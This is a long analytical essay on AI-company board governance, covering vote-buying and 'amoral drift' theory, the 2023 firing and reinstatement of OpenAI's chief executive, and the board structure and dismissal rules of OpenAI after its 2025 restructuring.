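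All of this assumes that only one party is trying to influence the board. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, considered two buyers who move in turn, where the losing buyer always gets a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. Suppose a supplier wants a contract from a board of seven indifferent directors, and a rival would spend up to $12 million to stop it. If the supplier pays only four directors, the rival has to win back just one, so the supplier must pay each of them $12 million, or $48 million in all. If the supplier pays all seven, the rival has to win back four, so $3 million each is enough and the total is $21 million. Paying every director would cost $20 million on a board of five and $22.5 million on a board of 15. The total depends little on board size, but it doubles if the rival's budget doubles.

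Banks later found a counterexample to one of the paper's propositions. Groseclose and Snyder admitted the error and corrected it with an extra assumption in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000). The error doesn't affect the arithmetic above.

Organized opposition protects a board better than extra members do. When an AI company considers a risky release, its investors know what they stand to gain, while the people it might harm are scattered and may not know that the board is meeting. Dal Bó similarly justifies studying a single buyer by noting that the other interested parties are often unorganized or badly informed.

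### Staff and suppliers with large stakes

A board can also give way to people who haven't tried to win over its members. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for how listed companies lose their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company with a social purpose and run it purely for profit. Small shareholders who would rather keep the purpose know that their own sale won't decide the outcome, so they sell at the higher price. Directors who want to keep control expect this and drop the purpose themselves.

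The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private at the time. Both companies had protected their boards from shareholders, but they had also given large stakes to their staff and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, have much more power than an ordinary shareholder. A shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or sue, but engineers can leave, and a supplier can cut off the servers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would more or less stop if Microsoft did that.

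Start-ups pay people in shares because they don't have enough cash, and this makes those people more willing to take risks. An employee on a salary gains little from a risky strategy and may lose the job if it fails, so would rather the company stayed stable, while an employee with shares gains a lot if the strategy succeeds. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year to February 2024, and has risen more than tenfold since.

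According to the chapter, the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 backed down without being captured, because staff and Microsoft could have left them in charge of an empty company. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about this. It also suggests that the board was too remote from the business to sense the mood, and cites remarks by OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, that his role is governance, not daily operations. But Taylor joined the board only after the dismissal, so his remarks are weak evidence about the directors who made it.

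The chapter describes some possible ways to weaken the pull towards profit. A company could give staff more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if it doesn't, and an outside body could judge the results in case the board has drifted. But such awards usually pay out after about three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. A company could also borrow cheaply on terms that turn the debt into shares if its founders abandon the mission. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company, so drift would be worth less to them, which amounts to a lower g. According to the chapter, few investors would probably lend on those terms.

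The best reply to this is that people with large stakes don't always want more profit. Many of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity, and Mowshowitz reports that the company gives employees special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to those pledges. He also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's trust. If so, the employees with the most voting power are the ones who have pledged the most, though they may still want the price to rise so the charities get more. The trustees own no shares, and Anthropic argued before the chapter appeared that this lets them weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'.

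Some of the staff at OpenAI may have revolted to protect their shares, but others may have done so because they trusted Altman or objected to a dismissal that the board had barely explained. A threat to resign doesn't reveal the motive behind it, and neither does a director's vote.

Anthropic is also no longer short of cash. Mowshowitz quotes the prospectus as listing $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments in June 2026, so the company could pay staff mostly in cash if they accepted it. It still depends on its suppliers as much as ever, because it has committed to around $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years.

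The listing made thousands of Anthropic's employees millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Somebody with that much money can afford to resign over a safety failure, or over the dismissal of a popular chief executive. But not everyone can sell yet. The National reports that locked-up shares will reach the market in stages, around the company's first earnings reports. Employees who are waiting to sell have a lot to lose if the board frightens investors, and dismissing the chief executive very likely would.

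## OpenAI in 2023: four directors fire the chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, while its staff were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors. By the following Tuesday night, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had agreed to leave the board.

Much of what the public knows about those days comes from Elon Musk's failed lawsuit against OpenAI. The jury did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so no court has decided whose account of the dismissal is right. The witnesses also had their own interests. Musk's lawyers offered the video testimony of Helen Toner, one of the four directors. Ilya Sutskever, another of the four, said in an October 2025 deposition that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and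 thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

### How nine directors became six

In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber reconstructed the board's membership from tax filings and old web pages. At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman, Sutskever (the chief scientist) and Greg Brockman (the president and board chair). The other six were Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University.

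Hoffman left the board early in the year, Zilis in March, and Hurd in July to run for president. Hoffman said he was avoiding the appearance of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded Inflection AI, which made a rival chatbot. But Albergotti (2023) reported in *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* that Altman had insisted he leave. Albergotti thought Hoffman might have had enough stature to stop Altman's dismissal. If so, Altman lost his best defender by taking a strict view of conflicts of interest.

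Nobody replaced the three directors who had left. Electing a new director required a majority of the existing ones, or four votes if all six took part. The board had three executives and three outsiders, so either group could block the other's candidates by voting together. Altman and other directors clashed for months over the empty seats, according to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times report based on more than 25 interviews and reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

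The table shows how each departure changed the votes needed to dismiss Altman. The last column assumes that Altman and Brockman would always vote against dismissal, and that each of the other directors independently had a 70% chance of voting for it.

| Directors in 2023 | Votes needed | Directors other than Altman and Brockman | Would the four November votes have been enough? | Chance of dismissal |
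|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, at the start of the year | 5 | 7 | No | 65% |
| 8, after Hoffman left | 5 | 6 | No | 42% |
| 7, after Zilis left | 4 | 5 | Yes | 53% |
| 6, after Hurd left | 4 | 4 | Yes | 24% |

On these odds the departures made Altman safer, but which directors left mattered more than how many. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left in quick succession.

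Loeber argued that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. One more director wouldn't have changed the number of votes required, but could have argued against the plan or warned Altman about it. It's also unclear how the three would have voted. Zilis regarded Altman as a friend, but several incidents made her doubt his candour, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, a report on her trial testimony. One was a proposed energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had financial interests. They disclosed these and didn't vote, but Zilis thought the deal came out of nowhere.

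The departures also reduced the share of directors who had joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. Three of the nine directors (Zilis, Hurd and Toner) had done so at the start of 2023, but only one of the six (Toner) by November. The average in the study of co-opted boards by Coles and his colleagues was 47%. That study was about dismissals for poor results, and Altman's results were excellent, but most of the directors who dismissed him did not owe him their seats.

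### The attempt to remove Helen Toner

In October 2023 Toner and colleagues at Georgetown published a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying a product and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT had seemed to cause. Altman phoned her to complain, since the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. She offered to write an apology to the board, and he accepted.

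Altman then called other directors and told them that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to people who knew of the conversations. When the directors asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said that Altman's recollection differed significantly from this account. In a later interview, Toner accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her out (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

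Removing Toner would have required four of the six votes, assuming the original bylaws still applied. Altman presumably had his own and Brockman's. Sutskever testified that he had at one point expressed support for her leaving, and called the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate". McCauley's vote would have been the fourth. That may be why a false claim about McCauley's opinion, if Altman made one, alarmed the other directors so much.

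Toner's removal alone would not have protected Altman from dismissal. On a board of five, three votes are a majority, so Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could still have dismissed him if they all agreed, just as all four had to agree when Toner was there. Her removal would have had a larger effect on the empty seats, because the three executives, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, would have outnumbered the two outsiders and could have elected whomever they liked. One new director loyal to Altman would have prevented his dismissal, which would again have required four votes when only three were available.

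The firing depended on Sutskever, who was turning against Altman. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the directors' discussions began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. That autumn Altman had promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, which Sutskever saw as a slight. Two people told the New York Times that Sutskever had threatened to quit, which his lawyer denied.

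### The vote and the bylaws

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. One or more of the three independent directors had asked for the memo, and he sent it only to those three, as a disappearing email. He testified that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear if he had learned of them. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. So nearly all of the memo's evidence came from two executives, and the independent directors would have struggled to collect it themselves.

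The four directors voted one by one on a 15-minute video call on Thursday 16 November. At noon the next day Altman joined a meeting, expecting only Sutskever, and found all four there. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman, the board's chair, didn't know about the meeting and lost his seat soon afterwards.

OpenAI's first bylaws, which took effect in January 2016, show how four directors could fire the chief executive in secret. California requires charities to file their bylaws, so the full text is public in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). These bylaws limited the board to seven members, so OpenAI had probably amended them by the time the board had nine. The rules that applied in November 2023 may have differed in other ways too.

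Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, any two directors could call a special meeting, but every director was entitled to 48 hours' notice by phone or email. That notice would have given Altman and Brockman two days to rally support. As is the default in Delaware, the board could act without a meeting only if every director, including Altman, consented in writing.

But OpenAI's bylaws, unusually, made the directors the nonprofit's only members. Members of a Delaware nonprofit play roughly the part of shareholders, and OpenAI's had the sole right to elect and remove directors. A majority of members could act by written consent, without a meeting or notice. The four directors could therefore sign a document as members that removed Altman and Brockman from the board. As the only remaining directors, they could then dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent.

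The order matters because the bylaws gave the board, not the members, the power to dismiss officers. It is unclear from public accounts which route the four directors took. According to a WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom, the initial bylaws let them make changes without notice.

Unless OpenAI had amended its 2015 certificate of incorporation, Altman's lawyers could have argued that the directors had no power to act as members. The certificate states that the corporation "shall not have any members", and it takes precedence over the bylaws. The dispute ended too quickly for a court to consider the argument.

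The bylaws required the directors to stand for election every year, but they were also the only voters.

### Five days in November

Altman first asked how he could help and told the directors he would support an interim chief executive, but he changed his mind within hours. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the board to say little in public, so in its statement it said only that Altman was "not consistently candid". Murati, whom the directors had chosen as interim chief executive, couldn't explain the firing to Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. Nadella asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious, and D'Angelo said no.

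That afternoon about 15 executives told the directors that they would all quit unless the board resigned. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it couldn't be the board's duty to let the company die, and Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way about the firing.

On Saturday morning D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman and asked him to help steady the company. More than two dozen supporters gathered at his house to lobby the board. Altman later described this to The New Yorker as a "sort of government-in-exile" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*). Murati joined the group and told the board that she could no longer be interim chief executive. Toner said afterwards that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board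 members replaced*).

The directors also spoke to Anthropic that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but the idea quickly collapsed. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about it and remembered Toner as the most supportive. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner replied on social media that she hadn't arranged the call and that he was wrong about the others' support.

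By Sunday Altman and his allies had set a deadline for the board to resign. In text messages released as evidence in Musk's case, and collected in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*, Altman asked Murati that evening whether things looked good or bad, and she answered, "Directionally very bad". The directors wanted a new chief executive that night, and she told him, "They don't care if everyone quits". Altman asked her whether a Microsoft takeover would give the board the governance it wanted. The directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch who favoured developing AI slowly.

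Shortly before midnight Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman. By then Altman and Murati were planning the next step, and he told her that the staff needed "a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join". The staff letter, which was meant to bring Altman back, was therefore at least partly his own idea. But he had asked earlier that evening whether the team should send the board a letter, so the staff may already have been thinking about one.

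At 1:16 on Monday morning Murati asked Nadella to confirm that Microsoft would offer every OpenAI employee a job with the same compensation. She told him that the organizers were taking this promise out of the public letter and passing it on privately. Nadella confirmed it at 7:10. The letter had nearly 500 signatures in the early hours and more than 700 later that morning, out of about 770 staff. Sutskever signed it, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

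Microsoft's promise made the threat much easier to carry out, because employees who resign in protest usually risk their income and these employees could keep theirs. The letter put pressure on the board whether or not they left. They also stood to lose the planned share sale if OpenAI collapsed. Still, the threat was at least partly real. On Monday morning Murati urged Nadella to show public support for the team, because rivals were recruiting OpenAI's researchers and she feared losing them.

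Even after Sutskever reversed his position, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were three of the four remaining directors, enough to keep Altman out. Nobody else could remove them, so Altman's side had to negotiate over who would replace them.

The directors wanted new members who could control Altman. They had proposed Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and both sides soon accepted him. Altman's camp suggested Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, who founded the software company VMware, among others. The two sides also disagreed about whether Altman should get his board seat back and whether a law firm should review his conduct. On Tuesday D'Angelo suggested Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, and Altman liked the idea. Altman then gave up his demand for a seat and accepted an investigation.

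Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, and Taylor became chair of a three-member board with Summers and D'Angelo. Summers had said he wanted to act as a broker. His role resembled that of the jointly chosen independent directors in the start-ups that Ewens and Malenko studied.

On paper, the new three-member board could dismiss Altman more easily than the old one. It needed only two votes and had no executives to defend him, whereas in November all four directors other than Altman and Brockman had to agree. In practice, its members had just seen Altman reinstated and three of the four directors who fired him leave the board, which may have discouraged another attempt.

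### The case against Altman, and his defence

Toner testified that no single incident led to the dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. She also testified that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). McCauley testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

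The directors relied on Altman to tell them whether he was following the rules, and some of their complaints concerned safety reviews. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The article also reports that directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund, though he said he didn't benefit from it.

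David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, testified that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying it didn't need one. Musk's lawyers accused Altman of doing this with GPT-4 Turbo, and Schizer's opinion assumed they were right, as Piedmont Exedra noted. Sutskever's memo made a related accusation, but he testified that he had heard it from Murati and had not checked with Kwon, the other executive involved. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the committee. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

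OpenAI's defence rests mostly on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which Taylor and Summers oversaw. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary also states that the board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. In May 2024, Taylor and Summers used the review to answer Toner's public criticism.

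In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued that Toner's critics had changed the subject. He said her main complaint had always been about trust, and according to the summary, trust had broken down. He also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't published the full report. The summary doesn't clear Altman of being less than candid, and a board doesn't need to prove misconduct before it replaces a chief executive it no longer believes. But the summary also criticized the directors for acting in haste and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and Sutskever's testimony supports that criticism.

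Taylor got his seat through a settlement that Altman had agreed to, which is a reason to treat his conclusions with some caution. But the old directors had also wanted him on the board, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent.

### Why the dismissal failed

According to the WIRED article, the board had arguably worked as intended. Directors with a public mission decided that they couldn't trust the chief executive and removed him on 17 November against the wishes of every large investor. McCauley testified that she had joined a nonprofit "structured to resist pressure from investors". But Sutskever testified that he had equity in OpenAI and hadn't worried about losing it, so the board's ban on financial interests evidently didn't cover employees.

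However, it's hard to call a design successful when its main decision lasted five days. The decision also depended on luck, because Sutskever thought a dismissal was impossible until three directors left within months of each other.

Inexperience explains many of the directors' mistakes. Sutskever testified that they rushed because they were inexperienced in board matters. He didn't know of any director who had interviewed the people named in his memo. They chose an interim chief executive who stopped supporting them within a day, and they gave Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, only a few minutes' warning. Albergotti argued that at a start-up, a board that appears to have a conflict of interest can be better than an inexperienced one, and that OpenAI should have kept Hoffman for that reason.

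Board size is a weaker explanation. A board of nine would have needed a fifth vote, and the fifth director might have asked harder questions. But a larger group would also have had more trouble keeping the plan secret, and the four feared that Altman would turn his network against them if he found out. If five of nine directors had dismissed him with the same one-line statement, the staff would probably have reacted similarly.

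Murati's behaviour suggests that a better explanation might not have saved the decision. She had supplied most of the evidence against Altman and, according to Bloomberg, testified that he had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Yet she helped organize the letter demanding his return. Sutskever wrote the memo, but he signed the letter four days after voting. Both knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, and both decided that losing the company would be worse than keeping him.

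The other 700 or so signatories had far less information. Some of them might have supported the directors, or at least stayed neutral, if they had read Sutskever's memo. That might have split the staff, and the board would have had a much better chance against half the staff than against nine-tenths. An experienced board could have prepared by publishing its reasons, securing a committed successor and talking to Microsoft first. Sarah Kreps, the Cornell researcher, said that the directors had acted in such a way that "there is no company left to implement a pro ...", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's unusual nonprofit structure led to dramatic ouster of sought-after CEO*. Better preparation might have left the board with a company to govern, though Microsoft could still have hired Altman and anyone who followed him.

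The outcome fits the Harvard Law Review's account of a board that backed down without being captured. More directors would have done little against pressure from people who didn't need the board's votes. A staff with less to lose from the board's decision might have helped, as might a supplier less able to rehire them all.

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" was not enough to keep the company working for the public good without regulation (Channel Futures, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, 2024). Toner later told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that hardly anyone currently controls the big AI companies. She wants them to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim (SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*). In November 2023, such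 auditors could have told the directors whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through its safety review, so that the board didn't have to depend on screenshots from one executive.

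## OpenAI's board after the 2025 restructuring

In 2023 one nonprofit board governed all of OpenAI and could dismiss the chief executive directly. OpenAI split that power between two boards on 28 October 2025. OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, runs the business, and its board hires and fires the chief executive. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, chooses OpenAI Group's directors. Eleven people fill the seats on the two boards, and nine of them sit on both.

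The Foundation would have lost this role under OpenAI's proposal of December 2024, in which the company would run itself and the nonprofit would pursue charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated for about a year before agreeing not to oppose a revised plan. Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers, campaigners and a former OpenAI employee that had opposed the change, says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general won 20 concessions.

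### How the Foundation controls the business

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds these shares, and the board can also remove them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation can replace them at any time.

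Both the Foundation and Group's shareholders can remove directors, though Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes that power as the Foundation's alone. Not For Private Gain explains that Group's charter lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, which is three directors on a board of nine. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the ordinary shares, Microsoft about 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors 47%. If all those shares vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes takes about 90% of the shares it doesn't own. Microsoft and the Foundation could block a removal together, and the Foundation would choose any replacement.

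The Foundation must also approve any change to Group's stated mission, any sale of Group's material assets and, with some exceptions for acquisitions, any new stock with the right to vote for directors. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a charter change that would end its sole right to appoint directors, which gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the change.

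Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose Group's directors. She presents this as a risk to anyone who buys OpenAI's shares, because a charity has to put its mission ahead of the share price. Bracy belongs to a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations that lobbied over the restructuring and has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose such risks before it sells shares to the public.

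The Foundation might be harder to capture if it sold its shares and warrant. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. The warrant is a right to buy more shares at a set price, and it pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might be better for the public. The directors wouldn't receive the money themselves, but they have committed the Foundation to spending $25 billion on health and AI resilience, so they have reason to want it. After a sale, the Foundation would keep its votes and lose most of that motive.

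Class N stock could also protect managers. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile bid from Elon Musk. If most of the Foundation's directors put the business first, the stock would mainly protect managers from Microsoft and other large shareholders.

### Nine people on both boards

The table lists the Foundation's 11 directors after the September 2026 appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The information on commercial ties comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), which published its list before Christiano joined.

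| Foundation director | Background | Also on Group's board? | Commercial tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | Chief executive of Sierra | Yes | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Quora's Poe service is a major customer |
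| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Yes | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Yes | None listed |
| David Vélez | Head of Nubank | Yes | Nubank is a customer |
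| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY | Yes | BNY is a customer |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | No, observer only | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | No, observer only | Joined after the list |

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their appointment to a possible stock market listing in 2027.

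The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to have two directors, Kolter and one other, who sit only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met the deadline about seven weeks early. Christiano announced his appointment on 9 September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation made him a non-voting observer on Group's board, like Kolter.

Whether this satisfies California's condition depends on what "current" means. Delaware asked only for two directors who don't serve on Group's board. California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI said a second Foundation director would "transition" to that role. Both phrases suggest that someone already on both boards would leave Group's, which would have left eight people on both instead of nine. But "current"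 could also mean in office at the deadline. An outsider who never served on Group's board may well be more independent than a director who has just left it.

The main weakness of the Foundation's control is that nine directors sit on both boards. When they meet as the Foundation, their duty is to the mission. When they meet as Group's board, they usually have to balance the mission against shareholders' returns, except on safety and security, where Group's charter allows them to consider only the mission. The attorneys general require yearly training on the difference. Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the business, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless", because they would be supervising themselves.

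Kolter and Christiano can decide a vote when the other nine directors are closely split. A majority of 11 is six, so if four or five of the nine want to replace a Group director, the votes of Kolter and Christiano could be enough to do it.

### What the two-thirds rule requires

OpenAI also changed the rule for dismissing its chief executive. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of Group's nonemployee directors. Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, was summarizing an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness on nonprofits, who concluded that Altman needed only two directors besides himself to stay in the job.

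These two statements appear to conflict. In May 2026 Group had seven voting directors, of whom Altman was the only employee. Two-thirds of the other six is four, which is also a simple majority of seven, so Altman would have needed three allies to block the vote, not two. Two would be enough if he counts towards the total, because two-thirds of seven rounds up to five, and two refusals among the other six would leave only four votes. Two would also be enough if the bylaw requires more than two-thirds of the six.

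Since Vélez and Vince joined, these readings give the same number. Group has eight nonemployee directors, and two-thirds of eight rounds up to six. If Altman counts, two-thirds of nine is also six.

The table compares the rules, including how they would have worked on the November 2023 board. It assumes that Altman, and Greg Brockman in 2023, would oppose dismissal if they had a vote, and that each other director independently has a 70% chance of supporting it.

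| Board and rule | Votes needed from the other directors | Refusals needed to save Altman | Chance of dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, majority of all six | 4 of 4 | 1 | 24% |
| November 2023, two-thirds of nonemployees | 2 of 3 | 2 | 78% |
| October 2025 to July 2026, majority of all seven | 4 of 6 | 3 | 74% |
| October 2025 to July 2026, two-thirds of nonemployees | 4 of 6 | 3 | 74% |
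| October 2025 to July 2026, two-thirds of all seven | 5 of 6 | 2 | 42% |
| Since July 2026, majority of all nine | 5 of 8 | 4 | 81% |
| Since July 2026, two-thirds on either reading | 6 of 8 | 3 | 55% |

Read literally, the rule was no stricter than a plain majority when OpenAI adopted it, because it excludes Altman's vote as well as raising the threshold. It would have made the 2023 dismissal much easier. Any two of D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley could have removed him without Ilya Sutskever, who was an employee. Requiring two-thirds of all six directors would have taken four votes, the same number that were cast to remove him.

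Under the literal rule, the appointment of two more outside directors raised the number of votes needed to dismiss Altman from four to six. Under a simple majority, it would have risen only from four to five. A bigger board with more outsiders therefore made Altman safer, even if the new directors are as willing to dismiss him as the others.

Shopifreaks compares the bylaw with a 2024 finding by the proxy adviser ISS that just over a third of S&P 500 companies still have supermajority rules. Most of those rules govern shareholder votes on matters such as charter changes, so the comparison is loose. Nvidia's majority rule is a better comparison, and by that standard OpenAI's chief executive now has unusual protection.

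### Getting round the rule

The two-thirds rule binds Group's board but not the Foundation's, and the Foundation can change who sits on Group's board. Suppose five of Group's eight nonemployee directors want to dismiss Altman, one vote short of two-thirds. The same five also sit on the Foundation's board. If Kolter or Christiano votes with them there, they have a majority of six out of 11 and can remove one of the three opponents from Group's board. That leaves seven nonemployee directors, and two-thirds of seven rounds up to five, so the original five can dismiss Altman. If Altman counts towards the total, they would also have to remove a second opponent or Altman himself.

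Four of the eight could also do it if they included both Kolter and Christiano. They could remove two opponents from Group's board, leaving six nonemployee directors. The four would then make up two-thirds of those directors.

All this assumes that the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, which is Delaware's default. Dismissing Altman would then take the votes of six of the ten other Foundation directors, so he would need five allies to prevent it, compared with three on Group's board. Under the table's 70% assumption, the chance of dismissing him would be 85%. The new directors might also be able to rewrite the bylaw, unless that takes the same two-thirds vote.

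Removing Altman by replacing Group's directors would be harder in practice. The Foundation's directors would have to remove a colleague from Group's board merely for disagreeing with them, and that colleague would stay on the Foundation's board and could object there. Votes at two boards would also be harder to keep secret from Altman than the single vote of 2023, and staff could still threaten to leave. If large shareholders backed Altman, they could try to remove up to three of Group's directors in a year, though the Foundation would fill those seats.

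The bigger obstacle to dismissing Altman is probably the directors' reluctance. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal, because the new members press the company harder for investor returns. But Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests and his* reported that some shareholders had privately questioned whether Altman should lead the company through a listing, and had suggested Taylor as a successor. Taylor responded with a statement praising Altman. Such a board might dismiss a chief executive for overspending, but it's less clear that it would do so for neglecting safety.

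### Who chose the directors, and whom they do business with

Apart from Altman himself and D'Angelo, all of Group's directors joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. The board's co-option is therefore seven of nine, or 78%, compared with an average of 47% in the research on large American companies. Inside Philanthropy notes that D'Angelo is the only remaining member of the board that dismissed Altman. Counting from Altman's return in November 2023, co-option is six of nine, or 67%, because Taylor joined as part of the same settlement. On the Foundation's board it is nine of 11 by the first count and eight of 11 by the second.

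These figures overstate Altman's influence in some cases. He had no seat when Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers elected Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman to the board in March 2024. But he has been a director ever since, and the Foundation's directors still elect their own successors.

If only employees count as insiders, Group's board has eight outsiders and one insider, well above the two-to-one ratio that Lipton and Lorsch wanted and that OpenAI's board did not meet in 2023. But *Not For Private Gain* identifies commercial ties for six of the nine directors, which would make the ratio of unconnected to connected directors one to two.

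The directors' business ties to OpenAI differ a lot. Sierra and Poe depend on OpenAI's models for their products, so Taylor and D'Angelo have good reason to want reliable access and low prices. A large bank like BNY has many other suppliers. Ogunlesi's firm would gain from a boom in AI data centres whoever runs OpenAI. These ties don't make the directors dependent on Altman personally, and a customer might welcome a more reliable chief executive. The ties are more likely to matter when the board considers delaying a model that the directors' own companies want to use.

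Every nonemployee director on Group's board has commercial ties or is co-opted, having joined after Altman became chief executive. D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, didn't owe him the seat but runs a major customer. The three directors with no listed ties, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman, are all co-opted. Removing Altman takes six votes, so those three would need the support of at least three of the five outside directors who have ties. Any three of those five could block his removal.

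OpenAI classed all its outside directors as independent in the list it published before Vélez and Vince joined. The agreement with California requires a majority of Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement, but Group's own board decides who qualifies. The agreement sets no limit on payments from a director's company, whereas the New York Stock Exchange's limit is usually 2% of that company's revenue. A start-up that builds its products on OpenAI's models, such as the chair's, could exceed that limit far more easily than a big bank, so a listing might cast doubt on the chair's independence.

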